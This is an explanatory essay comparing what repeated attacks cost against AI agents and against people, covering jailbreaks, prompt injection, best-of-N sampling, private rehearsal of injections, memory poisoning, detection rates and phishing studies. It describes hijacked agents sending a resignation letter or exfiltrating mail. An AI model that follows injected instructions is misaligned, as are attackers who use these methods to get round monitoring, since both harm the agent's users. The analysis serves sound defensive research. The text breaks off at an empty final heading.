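# What repeated attacks cost against AI agents and against people

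## Attacks on people, attacks on AI agents, and the argument about repetition

Social engineering means deceiving a person into doing something harmful. Phishing is social engineering by message, such as an email that looks like a bank's notice and asks for a password. Many employers send their own staff harmless phishing messages, such as a false parcel notice whose link leads to a page explaining the trick.

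Attackers can now use the same sort of deception on software. A language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, becomes an AI agent when other software lets it act, for instance through email, a browser or a code editor. The term has no settled definition, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum (an association of AI developers), gives a workable one: a system that uses external tools to carry out tasks for a user. A user who needs a dentist's appointment might leave an agent to check the calendar, open the clinic's booking page and fill in the form.

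*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describes an AI agent as running in a loop. Software sends the model a prompt, finds any request to use a tool in the model's output, runs the tool, and puts the result into the next prompt. Any text on the clinic's page therefore ends up in the same input as the user's instructions.

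A jailbreak is an input from a model's own user that gets the model to do something its safeguards should prevent. For example, if a school's homework helper is supposed to give hints but never answers, a pupil who rewords a question until it gives the answer has jailbroken it. Some jailbreaks work for only one question, but a universal jailbreak works on most requests in an area of misuse, so whoever finds one can reuse it.

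In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the agent acts for that party instead of its user. For example, the owner of a recipe page might add a line, invisible to human visitors, instructing AI readers to praise the owner's bakery. A user who asks for a summary of the recipe then gets an advertisement with it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a more serious example. A user asks an agent to summarise an inbox, and one email contains hidden instructions to send a month of internal messages to an outside address.

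People use the term "prompt injection" inconsistently. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI security, complained that people keep saying it when they mean jailbreaking, and the Frontier Model Forum counts a user's own malicious input as a "direct" injection. The narrower usage, which excludes such input, is better for questions of cost because a malicious user and a third-party attacker are in quite different positions.

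### What each attacker can see

A jailbreaker has what Vassilev and colleagues call query access, meaning that the attacker is the system's primary user and puts inputs to the model directly. The attacker sees every reply in full, usually within seconds, and can learn what to change even from a refusal. The attacker also decides when to try again and how often. Each jailbreaker spends time, pays for an account, and risks the provider noticing and closing it. One success is often enough, since the provider can't take back an answer the attacker has already read.

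An injector has only what the same taxonomy calls resource control, meaning control of a web page, an email or a document that some agent may later read. An attack that OpenAI's own testing turned up, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, shows how little else that includes. A malicious email sat in a user's inbox. Nothing happened until the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, at which point the agent came across the email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. (After a security update, the agent caught this attempt and asked the user how to proceed.)

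The injector in such a case does not choose when the agent reads the text or what task it is working on, and may not know which model is running or which tools it has. If the injector sees no result, the model may have ignored the instructions, a filter may have removed them, or no agent may have opened the email. The injector can see that the attack worked only when some effect reaches them, as when the forwarded messages arrive. The person harmed is usually the agent's user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

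An injector can partly overcome this blindness by subscribing to the same product and practising on it. OpenAI automated this kind of practice for its own defence. According to The Decoder, a language model trained as an attacker proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a complete trace of how the target agent would reason and act. The attacker model then revises the text and runs the simulation again. An outsider would probably see less than the full trace, but would at least see whether the practice agent followed the hidden instructions. During practice, the injector is therefore in nearly the same position as a jailbreaker, and the real attack may be a single email.

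### Is deceiving a model like deceiving a person?

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, a guide for the public, calls prompt injection a type of social engineering specific to conversational AI. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says the most effective real attacks have come to look more like social engineering and less like bare commands. It compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds and deals with strangers all day, some of whom lie. The employer expects some lies to succeed and limits how much the worker can refund.

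The Decoder calls the comparison between phishing and prompt injection misleading. Phishing exploits inattention, trust and time pressure, and people can learn to resist it, whereas injection exploits a technical flaw: a language model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from an attacker's. This difference matters a good deal for who should fix the problem but less for what an attack costs, since an attacker who wants a file forwarded can compare the price of deceiving an employee with the price of deceiving the employee's agent without caring why either deception works. Price is also the natural measure if neither weakness will go away. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's judgement that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

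People do have defences that could make them more expensive to attack. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) describes one that language models lack, an interruption reflex that makes people stop and reconsider when something seems off. People also remember who has helped and who has hurt them, and workplaces add procedures and a manager to ask. But memory can also help an attacker. The same paper notes that the most successful frauds are often slow, with the swindler building trust over many contacts before asking for money. That kind of fraud depends on the victim remembering the earlier contacts.

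### Why a failed attack can work the next time

A language model can reply differently to the same input. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. If, after a suspicious email, 97% of the probability were on tokens that begin an ordinary summary and 3% on tokens that begin carrying out the email's hidden instruction, about one run in 33 would start to follow the instruction. Real replies involve hundreds of draws, and each draw changes the probabilities for later ones, so two runs from the same starting point can end very differently. Operators can reduce the randomness until the software nearly always picks the most likely token, and an attacker then gains little by resending an identical text.

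The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) argues in a technical blog post, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, that an attacker who can try repeatedly without significant cost becomes more likely to succeed eventually, because the same task can end differently each time.

The model also retains nothing from failed attacks. Its weights, the numbers fixed in training, do not change while people use it, and its only information about the current conversation is the text in the prompt. When a session ends, the model can no longer access that text. An attacker making a hundredth attempt in a new session therefore faces the model in the same state as on the first, unless the developer has released a new version in between.

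Vassilev and colleagues list memory among the additional features that developers may give an agent. It usually takes the form of stored notes that the software puts back into later prompts. An agent might use these notes to recognise a sender who has tried to attack it before. But attackers can also corrupt them. The Frontier Model Forum warns of "memory poisoning", in which false information enters an agent's store and continues to influence its behaviour long after the original source is gone. Providers can separately keep logs of what users and agents do, so they may have a record of an attempt even if the model retains nothing from it.

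### Three things called repetition

Arguments about repeated attacks often run together three activities that work for different reasons.

An attacker can send the same text to the same target again. Against a model, the attacker needs no new ideas, because the model's output varies randomly and a repeat may succeed where an earlier attempt failed. CAISI's staff repeated attacks this way, attempting each of five hijacking tasks 25 times. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to an untrusted recipient to stealing files and demanding a ransom. A person who receives the identical message 25 times is in a different situation by the last one, having already received it 24 times.

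Trying different texts on one target works when the target has a weakness that the earlier texts missed, and it works faster when the attacker can see how each attempt failed. An attacker who changes the attack in response to the target's behaviour is called adaptive. CAISI also tested adaptive attacks, working with the UK AI Security Institute. Testers wrote new attacks for one model using a random subset of tasks, then measured them on tasks they had held back. Con artists also change their story when a victim hesitates, but the victim can remember the previous story.

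The remaining kind of repeated attack sends one text to many targets. Mass phishing has always worked this way, and it relies on variety among people, since somebody in a large enough crowd will be tired, hurried or actually waiting for a parcel. Against agents, the same method relies on the targets being alike. Anthropic warns that the attacker need not pick a victim, because the same email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that summarises it. This assumes that the email works and that the agents are alike in the ways that affect whether it does. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards, so even two copies of one model may not be equally easy to attack. When copies really are alike, their results are correlated, and a text that fails on the first agent will probably fail on most of the others.

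The distinction affects what a count of attempts means. A thousand attempts might be a thousand tries against one inbox, a thousand versions of an attack, or one version delivered to a thousand people.

### The argument in five premises

The case that agents are the cheaper target combines all three kinds of repetition. It runs as follows.

1. A failed attempt on an agent costs the attacker little and leaves no memory in the target.
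2. The attacker's chances of success therefore add up over attempts.
3. Attackers can automate the search for a working attack and rehearse it in private.
4. An attack that works on one copy of a model works on the others.
5. Using different models, or adding randomness, does not restore the cost.

Conclusion: agents are cheaper to attack, per success, than people.

Each premise is a factual claim, and the later sections test each one against measured results.

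The first two premises concern a single target. One roll of a die gives a six only one time in six, but four rolls give at least one six slightly more than half the time. This calculation assumes that the die is the same on every roll. If a target grows warier after each failed attack, later attempts are less likely to succeed, and if the attacker loses access to the target, they never happen. The second premise therefore depends on the first. People don't seem to stay the same between attempts, since an employee who spots one false invoice may look harder at the next and may warn the whole office.

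The third premise concerns the effort an attacker makes before approaching a real victim. Vassilev and colleagues describe a setup with three models: one writes attacks, another acts as the target, and a third judges whether the attack worked. No human needs to refine the attempts, and the attacker only needs to be able to send queries. Attackers can rehearse even more privately with models whose weights anyone can download, because no provider is watching. A swindler can practise a telephone script on friends, but has no exact copy of the intended victim to practise on.

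Under the fourth premise, the attacker can spread that preparation over many targets. The premise concerns copies of one model, so it is weaker than the claim that attacks carry over from one model to a different one. Vassilev and colleagues also distinguish "universal" attacks, which work across many separate queries, from "transferable" ones, which work on models other than the one where the attacker found them. A jailbreak can be either without being the other.

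The fifth premise addresses an obvious objection. If sameness is the problem, a defender could run several different models, so that no single text defeats them all, or vary something in a way the attacker cannot predict. One defence in the NIST taxonomy makes several randomly altered copies of each prompt and pools the model's answers. Supporters of the argument reply that different models may share weaknesses and so fail on the same inputs. Vassilev and colleagues raise this concern about filters, which may fail together with the models they monitor. Supporters also reply that an attacker with unlimited attempts can keep trying until the random variation happens to let an attack through.

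The argument can hold even if some of its premises are false. If defenders notice failed attempts and shut the attacker out, the first premise fails, but an attacker who has rehearsed in private may need only one real attempt. In that case, the third and fourth premises are enough to support the argument. If every agent had its own weaknesses, the fourth premise would fail, but patient repetition against one valuable target could still take little effort. Jailbreakers rely mostly on the first two premises, since they can retry at will. Injectors rely more on the third and fourth, since they often get one delivery and no reply.

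The conclusion also compares agents with people, so facts about agents alone cannot establish it. Phishing emails cost very little to send too, and a mass mailing does not depend on any particular recipient being gullible. Showing that agents are cheaper to attack requires knowing the cost of a successful attack on people, measured the same way and for the same gain.

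## How to calculate the cost of a successful attack

An attacker choosing between an employee and the employee's agent needs to know the cost per success, which is everything spent on all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of attempts that succeed. The worked examples use illustrative numbers, not measurements of real attacks.

### Repeated attempts on one target

Let p be the attack success rate, the chance that a single attempt works. An attempt then fails with chance 1 − p. If attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next, k attempts all fail with chance (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success within k attempts is therefore

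1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.02, ten attempts succeed 18% of the time, 50 attempts 64% of the time, and 200 attempts 98% of the time.

If each attempt succeeds with chance p, the mean number of attempts up to the first success is 1/p. Call this mean M. The attacker always makes one attempt and, with chance 1 − p, fails and has to start again, so M = 1 + (1 − p)M, which gives M = 1/p. For p = 0.02, this is 50 attempts. If each attempt has a marginal cost of c, a success costs c/p on average, or 50 cents at a cent per attempt. More than half of attackers would succeed by the 35th attempt, but a few would need over 200.

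The formula requires the attempts to differ in some way. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) notes that in automated jailbreak tests, the hundredth attempt repeats the first if neither the attack nor the target varies.

Using several defences in a row can make p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, very small. If each of n filters independently misses a share q of attacks, a share q^n gets past all of them. An attacker needs five attempts on average to get past one filter that misses a fifth of attacks, and 125 to get past three such filters. The increase is smaller if the filters tend to miss the same attacks.

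### When some targets are harder than others

Tests of models usually report an average success rate over many requests, and putting that average into the formula can give badly wrong answers. Suppose a tester tries to get a model to answer 100 requests that it should refuse. An attempt works one time in five for half of the requests and one time in a thousand for the other half, so the average success rate is about 10%.

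| Attempts on each request | Share answered, if every request had the average rate | Actual share answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 55% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 82% |

The early attempts succeed mostly on the easy requests. After that, nearly all the remaining requests are hard and the curve flattens, even though each request follows the formula exactly. The mean number of attempts is also about 500 instead of 10, because it averages 5 for the easy half and 1,000 for the hard half. Yet 19 attempts are enough to succeed on half of the requests. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) tested 40 models and reports that the mean effort far exceeded the median on nearly all of them, because a few hard prompts dominated the average.

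Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out when the curve flattens as a power law. Under a power law, the share of requests still unanswered after k attempts falls in proportion to k^(−b) for some constant b, so each doubling of attempts removes the same fraction of what is left. They proved that the average curve has this shape for large k only if very hard requests are common enough. Specifically, the density of requests with success rate p must behave like p^(b − 1) near p = 0. A small b means that many requests are close to impossible. They used this result to explain why Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, didn't follow a power law in earlier jailbreak data, where every prompt had succeeded against it within the attempts allowed.

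This matters for anyone who wants to predict the effect of a thousand attempts from a hundred. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assumed that success rates across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. One of its parameters, α, plays the role of b. If a share s of requests gives way within n attempts, the predicted share for a larger number N is

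1 − (1 − s)(n/N)^α.

For example, if 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the predicted success rate for 1,000 attempts is 84%. If all requests were equally hard, it would be 99.99%. In the paper's tests, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. The paper also reports that one attack method can start behind another and overtake it within 15 attempts, so a ranking by single-attempt success may not hold for an attacker who keeps trying.

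Feng and colleagues often found α below 1. In their model, the mean number of attempts across all requests is then infinite, because the nearly impossible requests outweigh all the others. Any finite mean from a real test would therefore depend heavily on when the testers gave up. However, *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that success under repeated sampling does not follow a clean power law and uses a different distribution of difficulty, so predictions far beyond the tested range deserve some caution.

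### Being caught

So far nothing stops the attacker from continuing. Let d be the detection rate, the chance that a defender notices a failed attempt and ends the attack. On each attempt the attacker succeeds with chance p, or fails unnoticed with chance (1 − p)(1 − d) and is back at the start. If S is the chance of eventual success, then S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S, and so

S = p/(p + d − pd).

With p = 0.02 and d = 0, S is 1, so an attacker who keeps trying is certain to succeed eventually. With d = 0.05, S falls to about 29%, because each attempt has a 2% chance of success and a roughly 5% chance of discovery. If the attacker rehearses until p = 0.5, the same detection rate leaves a 95% chance of success, so this kind of detection is much better at stopping guesswork than prepared attacks.

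Detection doesn't necessarily raise the cost per success, though. With p = 0.02 and d = 0.05, an attack lasts 14.5 attempts on average before it succeeds or is discovered. Since 29% of attacks succeed, the attacker still needs an average of 50 attempts per success, the same as without detection. The cost per success therefore stays the same if the attacker loses nothing when caught and can move on to an equally good target.

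What raises the price is the loss that discovery brings, such as a closed account. If each discovery costs the attacker L, the cost per success becomes

c/p + L × d(1 − p)/p.

In the example, the attacker is caught an average of 2.45 times per success. If a replacement account costs $20, getting caught adds $49 to the 50 cents spent on attempts. An attacker who wants one particular company's files can't switch to an equally good target, so the 71% chance of being shut out matters more than the average cost.

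Treating d as constant is a simplification. A provider might notice nothing unusual in 20 separate failures and then connect them all on the 21st. With a human target, failed attempts may also lower p.

### Spreading the cost over many targets

An attacker may also spend a fixed cost, F, on developing an attack before using it on anyone. Suppose the attacker then sends it once to each of N targets, at a marginal cost of c each, and it works on a share t of them, the transfer rate. The attacker spends F + Nc in total and succeeds Nt times, so the cost per success is

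F/(Nt) + c/t.

Take N = 10,000, t = 0.05 and c = $0.01. There are 500 successes, and the deliveries cost 20 cents per success. If the attack cost $300 to develop, that adds 60 cents, for a total of $0.80. If it cost $15,000, the total is $30.20. The number of targets matters as much as the development cost:

| Targets | Cost per success if F = $300 | Cost per success if F = $15,000 |
|---|---|---|
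| 100 | $60.20 | $3,000.20 |
| 10,000 | $0.80 | $30.20 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.21 | $0.50 |

With a million targets, even the expensive attack costs less per success than the cheap one does with 10,000. The cost per success can't fall below c/t, which is 20 cents here, however many targets there are. Defenders can increase F by making models harder to attack. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates F in dollars for universal jailbreaks. Defenders can also reduce N by responding quickly. If a provider blocks the attack after 500 deliveries, the attacker gets only 25 successes, and the cost per success rises from $0.80 to $12.20 for the cheap attack and from $30.20 to $600.20 for the expensive one.

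The transfer rate is an average, so a rate of 5% might mean that each text works on one agent in 20. If all the agents are alike, it might instead mean that one text in 20 works on every agent and the rest work on none. In the second case, an attacker with a private copy of the agent could test the texts first and send only the one that works. That would bring t close to 1 but increase F somewhat.

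### Turning access into money

A successful attack may still lose money. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) compares two imaginary criminals. Carl runs scalable attacks, meaning that reaching twice as many people costs him less than twice as much. Klara runs targeted attacks, which take effort for each person, so her costs double when she attacks twice as many people. For both, income is the number of people attacked, times the share who fall for it, times the average amount taken from each victim.

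Herley illustrated the difference with a real spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If Carl only broke even on this campaign, he spent $2,800 to reach 350 million people. Klara, spending an hour at the minimum wage on each person, would reach 386 people for the same money. To match Carl's income, she must earn about 900,000 times as much per person targeted, through a higher success rate, richer victims or both. Herley cited an experiment in which personalised phishing succeeded 4.5 times as often as the generic kind. Even with that success rate, Klara would have to get about 200,000 times as much from each victim as Carl does.

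Klara therefore needs targets who are far more valuable than average, and she needs to be able to identify them. In a later paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley showed that this is hard. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and Klara needs one attack in 20 to pay, she must find a visible feature that is 500 times more common among worthwhile targets than among everyone else. Most people are safe from Klara because they aren't worth an hour of her time. Carl has no reason to be selective, because with scalable attacks "you attack everyone as often as possible," as Herley told Threatpost in 2010 (*The Economics of Targeted Attacks*).

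Herley made this argument before language models could write a convincing email. Klara, the targeted attacker, is limited by the hour of human work that each victim takes. If software can research a victim and write the message for a few cents, personalised phishing becomes a scalable attack like Carl's. Prompt injections can be scalable, like an email that works on any agent that summarises an inbox, or targeted, like an injection that a person has to write around a single firm's procedures.

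Even a scalable attack meets Herley's condition for profit only if the average gain over all attacks, successful or not, exceeds all costs, including those of finding victims and turning access into money. Turning access into money can be the hardest step. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief with a stolen password often needs a "money mule", someone who accepts the reversible transfer and sends the money on in an irreversible form. A mule is useful only once or twice before transfers start to bounce. According to Herley, the supply of mules limits this business more than the supply of passwords does.

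If an attacker can turn only a share m of successes into money, the cost of each success that yields money is the cost per success divided by m. With m = 0.01, the illustrative $0.80 becomes $80 and the $30.20 becomes $3,020, before any payment to money mules. Reducing m can therefore work as well as reducing p, and a bank can reduce m without making its customers harder to deceive.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) uses similar reasoning to explain why so many careless people come to no harm. Suppose that 1% of people use their dog's name as their banking password, that software can find the dog's name for 1% of people, and that it can find the bank username for 1% of people. If the three are unrelated, a thief can break into the accounts of only one person in a million this way. If a hundred thieves try this, they all break into the same few accounts and have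 to share the money.

The thief can't tell which accounts will open, and so pays to attack careful customers as well as careless ones. Florêncio and Herley concluded that a mass attacker faces the combined effort of all the users, while an attacker targeting one person faces only that person's weakest point. A careless person may be safe because too few others are careless in the same way. Their other reasons why a possible attack may never happen include the existence of a cheaper attack on the same accounts and the bank catching the fraud afterwards.

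Identical copies of an AI agent may lack the protection that people get from differing from each other, but an attacker would still have to make money from access to them. An agent with permission to make payments might save the attacker a step, though the bank could reverse the payment.

These arguments also apply only to attackers who want money from strangers. Florêncio and Herley explicitly excluded attackers motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, and determined campaigns against a chosen target. The arguments don't fit many jailbreakers either. Someone who wants a forbidden answer for their own use succeeds as soon as the AI gives it, so for them m is effectively 1.

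### Recent measures of cost for attacks on models

In 2026 several groups of researchers proposed ways to include the attacker's effort in tests of language models. Their measures cover the cost of making attempts but not the value of a success to the attacker.

The most direct measure is mean effort divided by success rate. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) uses it to evaluate a defence that trains a model to look for signs of manipulation across a whole conversation before it replies. Across seven kinds of multi-turn attack, the cost per success with the defence was 3.1 to 122 times that of the undefended model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

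If all requests are equally hard, this measure equals 1/p no matter when the testers stop. Otherwise, it depends heavily on when they stop. For the 100 requests in the table above, half easy and half hard, it is 16 attempts per success if testers give up after 10 tries, 91 if they give up after 100, and 390 if they give up after 1,000. Miah and colleagues counted each failure as having used the maximum allowed effort, so their results depend on that maximum in the same way.

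The multiplier of 122 also rests on very few successes. The defended model complied with two of 120 requests (1.7%) in that test, and a third success would have reduced the multiplier to roughly 80. Miah and colleagues measured effort in conversation turns for some attacks and in whole attempts or rounds of rewriting for others, so an attacker can't use the measure to find the cheapest attack. An attacker would also need to know the starting price, since 122 times a tenth of a cent is about 12 cents.

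Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, avoided the problem of units by measuring every attack in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. They plotted the share of requests on which an attack had succeeded against the computation used so far. From these curves they calculated the computation needed to succeed on half of the requests and the average success per unit of computation. Against the untuned version of an open model called Tulu 3, three types of attack all succeeded on every request within ten queries. But an attack that used the model's internal gradients needed 6.4 times as much computation to succeed on half of the requests as one that used ready-made templates.

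Computation is only part of the cost of an attack. It leaves out human work but includes running the target model, so large models look harder to attack simply because they are large. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the gradient attack needed 20 times as much computation against the largest Qwen2.5 model they tested as against the smallest. The largest model was about 15 times the size, and each step takes correspondingly more computation, so most of the increase probably came from the extra computation per step, not from a longer search. An attacker who uses a provider's model pays the provider's price per token instead.

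Measuring cost at the point where an attack succeeds on half of requests can also mislead. One attack succeeded on 42% of requests within the ten queries allowed, but its cost counted as infinite because it never reached 50%. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested small open models and stopped at ten queries, far fewer than a patient attacker would try.

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Menon and Cheng (2026) adjusted the success rate by taking off points for slow successes, reasoning that every extra call to the target gives a monitoring system another chance to notice the attack. A failure scores 0 and a success on the first call scores 1. The score for a success falls with the square of the share of allowed steps used, down to a minimum of 0.8. Menon and Cheng chose this minimum without deriving it from detection data.

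For one attack, in which a second model rewrites the prompt after each refusal, the new score was exactly 0.8 times the ordinary success rate on all three models tested. On one of them, a 60% success rate became a score of 48%. Every success was counted as taking the full 20 calls, so the new score added no information about the attack's speed.

The discount also depends on the share of the budget used, not the number of calls, so an attack that uses all of its 20 calls loses the same 20% as one that uses all of its 250. If the discount represented the risk of detection, a defender would notice about 1.2% of failed calls in the first case and 0.09% in the second. There is no obvious reason for a defender to notice failed calls 13 times as often because the attacker planned a shorter attack.

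## What it costs to deceive people

Criminals do not publish their financial records, so most of what is known about the cost of deceiving people comes from researchers who have infiltrated spam networks, interviewed scam workers or sent harmless phishing emails.

### Mass mailing

For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They changed the links in some of the emails Storm was already sending, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised site on the researchers' servers.

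One campaign, which Herley later used as his example of a scalable attack, advertised an online pharmacy. Over 26 days, Storm tried to send 347.6 million of the altered emails. They brought 10,522 visits to the copied shop, and 28 visitors reached the purchase page. The researchers counted each of these as a sale, and together they would have brought in $2,731.88. Spammers charged a little under $80 per million emails, so hiring one to run the campaign would have cost almost $28,000, or nearly $1,000 per sale. Kanich and colleagues suggested that Storm's operators were advertising for themselves, since hardly anyone paying that price could have made a profit.

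Most of the emails failed before anyone could read them. Mail servers accepted only about 24%, and spam filters then removed nearly all of those. In the researchers' own test accounts, about one pharmacy email in 15,000 reached a Gmail inbox and none reached a Hotmail inbox. The low success rate is therefore a poor measure of how sceptical people are.

The price also depends on what counts as success. Two other Storm campaigns tried to get people to download and run a program that, in the real version, would have added their computers to the network. About 8% of visitors ran it, whereas 0.3% of the pharmacy's visitors tried to buy something. If sending cost the same, each infected computer would have cost between $14 and $21. Kanich and colleagues warned strongly against applying their rates to other campaigns. Some of the pharmacy's 28 customers may also have known what they were buying.

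### When labour is the main cost

Spear phishing uses details about a particular person, such as a current project or a colleague's name. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) timed themselves researching four targets and writing the emails by hand. Research took about 23 minutes per target and writing another 10. They assumed a low-paid attacker earning the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, which comes to about $3 per email, compared with less than a hundredth of a cent for spam.

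Romance-baiting scams need far more work. A scammer befriends or courts a stranger by text for weeks or months, then steers them to a fake cryptocurrency platform. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations. Most were low-level scammers, and many of those were victims of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff contacted strangers and built their trust. The other 13% included money launderers, technical staff and the managers who took the money.

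Equipment is cheap by comparison. One worker had heard that a copy of a fraudulent trading site cost a little over $200, and the identity documents for a fake profile cost $70 to $100. However, the syndicates hold many workers by force and impose debts on them (managers billed one for "breathing seaside air"), so wages are a poor guide to the cost of the labour.

To avoid wasting this labour, the scammers ask early about jobs, family and investments, and drop anyone who has little money, replies rarely or keeps expressing doubts. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $5.47 an hour, a loss of $50,000 would pay for more than 9,000 hours of conversation. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts over four years.

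### What repetition does to employees

The best evidence on repeated attempts comes from employers who test their own staff. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) analyses tests at a large company whose businesses include logistics and finance. Over 15 months, the company sent eight different phishing emails at random times to each of 14,733 employees. Employees clicked on 5.67% of the emails, and for 4.14% of them did something dangerous, such as entering a password. By the end, 32.1% of employees had clicked at least once and 25.4% had done something dangerous.

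*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months, and a click counted as a failure. In the first month 9.7% failed, and by the eighth 56% had failed at least once.

Click rates varied widely with the subject of the email. A message about an Outlook password got clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about a change to the vacation policy got clicks from 30.8%. At those rates, an attacker would need to send about 55 password emails per click, but just over three vacation emails.

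The formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, provides a comparison for these results. If all employees were equally likely to click and earlier emails made no difference, Lain's average rate of 5.67% would lead 37% of employees to click at least once in eight emails. The hospital's counts imply an average rate of 12.7%. They cover about 7.5 emails per person, because staff came and went and the researchers removed some faulty data. The table extends the calculation to people who clicked more than once.

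| Study | Emails clicked | Share of employees expected from the formula | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues | 1 or more | 37% | 32% |
| | 2 or more | 7% | 10% |
| Ho and colleagues | 1 or more | 64% | 56% |
| | 2 or more | 24% | 26% |
| | 3 or more | 6% | 10% |
| | 4 or more | 1% | 3.5% |

In both studies, more people never clicked, and more clicked repeatedly, than would be expected if everyone were equally likely to click. As with a mix of easy and hard requests to a model, projecting from the average rate therefore overstates how many people will eventually click.

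Some of the difference between employees in Lain's study was deliberate. Two-thirds of employees saw a warning above each test email, and they clicked on about 3.5% of the emails, compared with 10% for those who saw none. The effect of the warnings may be exaggerated, because the company put them on its tests but not on other suspicious mail. Applying the formula separately to employees with and without warnings lowers the expected share of clickers from 37% to 35%, still above the actual 32%. Employees also differed by age and job. Those aged 18 and 19 clicked most, and people who used one specialised program all day were more vulnerable than people who hardly used a computer at work.

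Being careful did not make anyone immune. Hundreds of hospital employees avoided seven emails and then clicked on the eighth.

### Whether people learn or tire

If people learned a lot from being fooled, repeated failures should be rarer than the formula predicts. They were more common, although large differences between people could hide a modest amount of learning. A better test is to choose at random which employees to train, as both studies did.

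At the hospital, employees in four groups saw a training page whenever they clicked, while a control group saw only an error message. Training reduced the average failure rate by 1.7 percentage points. One reason the effect was small is that people hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing later tests than those who received one but didn't complete it. Completing a static page brought no such benefit, which suggests that the interactive exercise taught people something, and that the difference wasn't only due to careful people being more likely to finish.

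Lain and colleagues found that training made employees click more. Those assigned to it clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for an equally large group without it. The training may have reassured them, since 43% of the questionnaire respondents who remembered the training page said that seeing it had made them feel safe. According to Ho and colleagues, a later study by Lain's group found a small benefit from training, but emails that merely warned of consequences for failing again worked just as well.

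Employees showed little sign of fatigue. Hospital employees who had seen training before completed it about as often as those seeing it for the first time (24% and 23%). At the company Lain studied, employees kept reporting suspicious emails at a steady rate for 15 months.

These findings weaken the contrast between a model that retains nothing from failed attacks and a person who remembers them. Remembering one email seems to give a person little protection against a different one a month later. But the tests didn't measure what happens when attempts come quickly. Nobody sent an employee 25 versions of an email in an afternoon, or changed the story after seeing how the employee reacted. Some hospital staff got the same email twice, but six months apart.

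The tests also don't measure how often real crimes succeed. The hospital set its mail system to let the test emails through, so its rates apply only to emails that reach an inbox. In addition, a click does not always lead to a loss. At Lain's company, the number of dangerous actions was 73% of the number of clicks, but the company did not check whether the passwords people entered were real. The 73% is also too high because the company could record that an employee had opened an attachment only if the employee also enabled its macros (small programs inside a document).

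### How one report can protect everyone else

An attack on a workplace can fail because one recipient tells the others. The company in Lain's study gave its staff a button for reporting suspicious emails, and they used it on 9.4% of the test emails, more than twice as often as they did something dangerous. About 10% of the reports came within five minutes of the email's arrival, and 30% to 40% within half an hour.

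If an attacker emails employees one at a time and any report ends the attack, a success rate of 4.14% and a detection rate of about 9.5% give the attacker a 31% chance of deceiving someone before a colleague reports an email, according to the formula for detection. In a mass mailing, the outcome depends on whether someone clicks before the first report. Lain and colleagues estimated that if 100 employees received the same email, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would probably arrive within five minutes. They inferred this from emails sent at different times, since the company never sent a large batch at once.

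The attacker may need much longer than five minutes. In the Storm pharmacy campaign, only a tenth of the people who visited the site did so immediately, and another tenth took between a week and a month. An employer that quickly deletes a reported email from every inbox could therefore prevent many later clicks.

Employees' reports also helped against real attacks. In the last five months of the study, they led the researchers to 252 large phishing campaigns with a total of 28,830 emails. Many reports were mistaken, but an automatic second check left the company's IT staff with only about 1.5 emails a day to examine by hand.

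This defence works only if someone receives the report and can act on it. A person at home being courted by a stranger has no such report button. Romance scammers also move promising targets from dating sites and social media to encrypted apps, supposedly for privacy, which isolates the victims and keeps the conversation away from the platforms' safeguards.

### What automation does to the price

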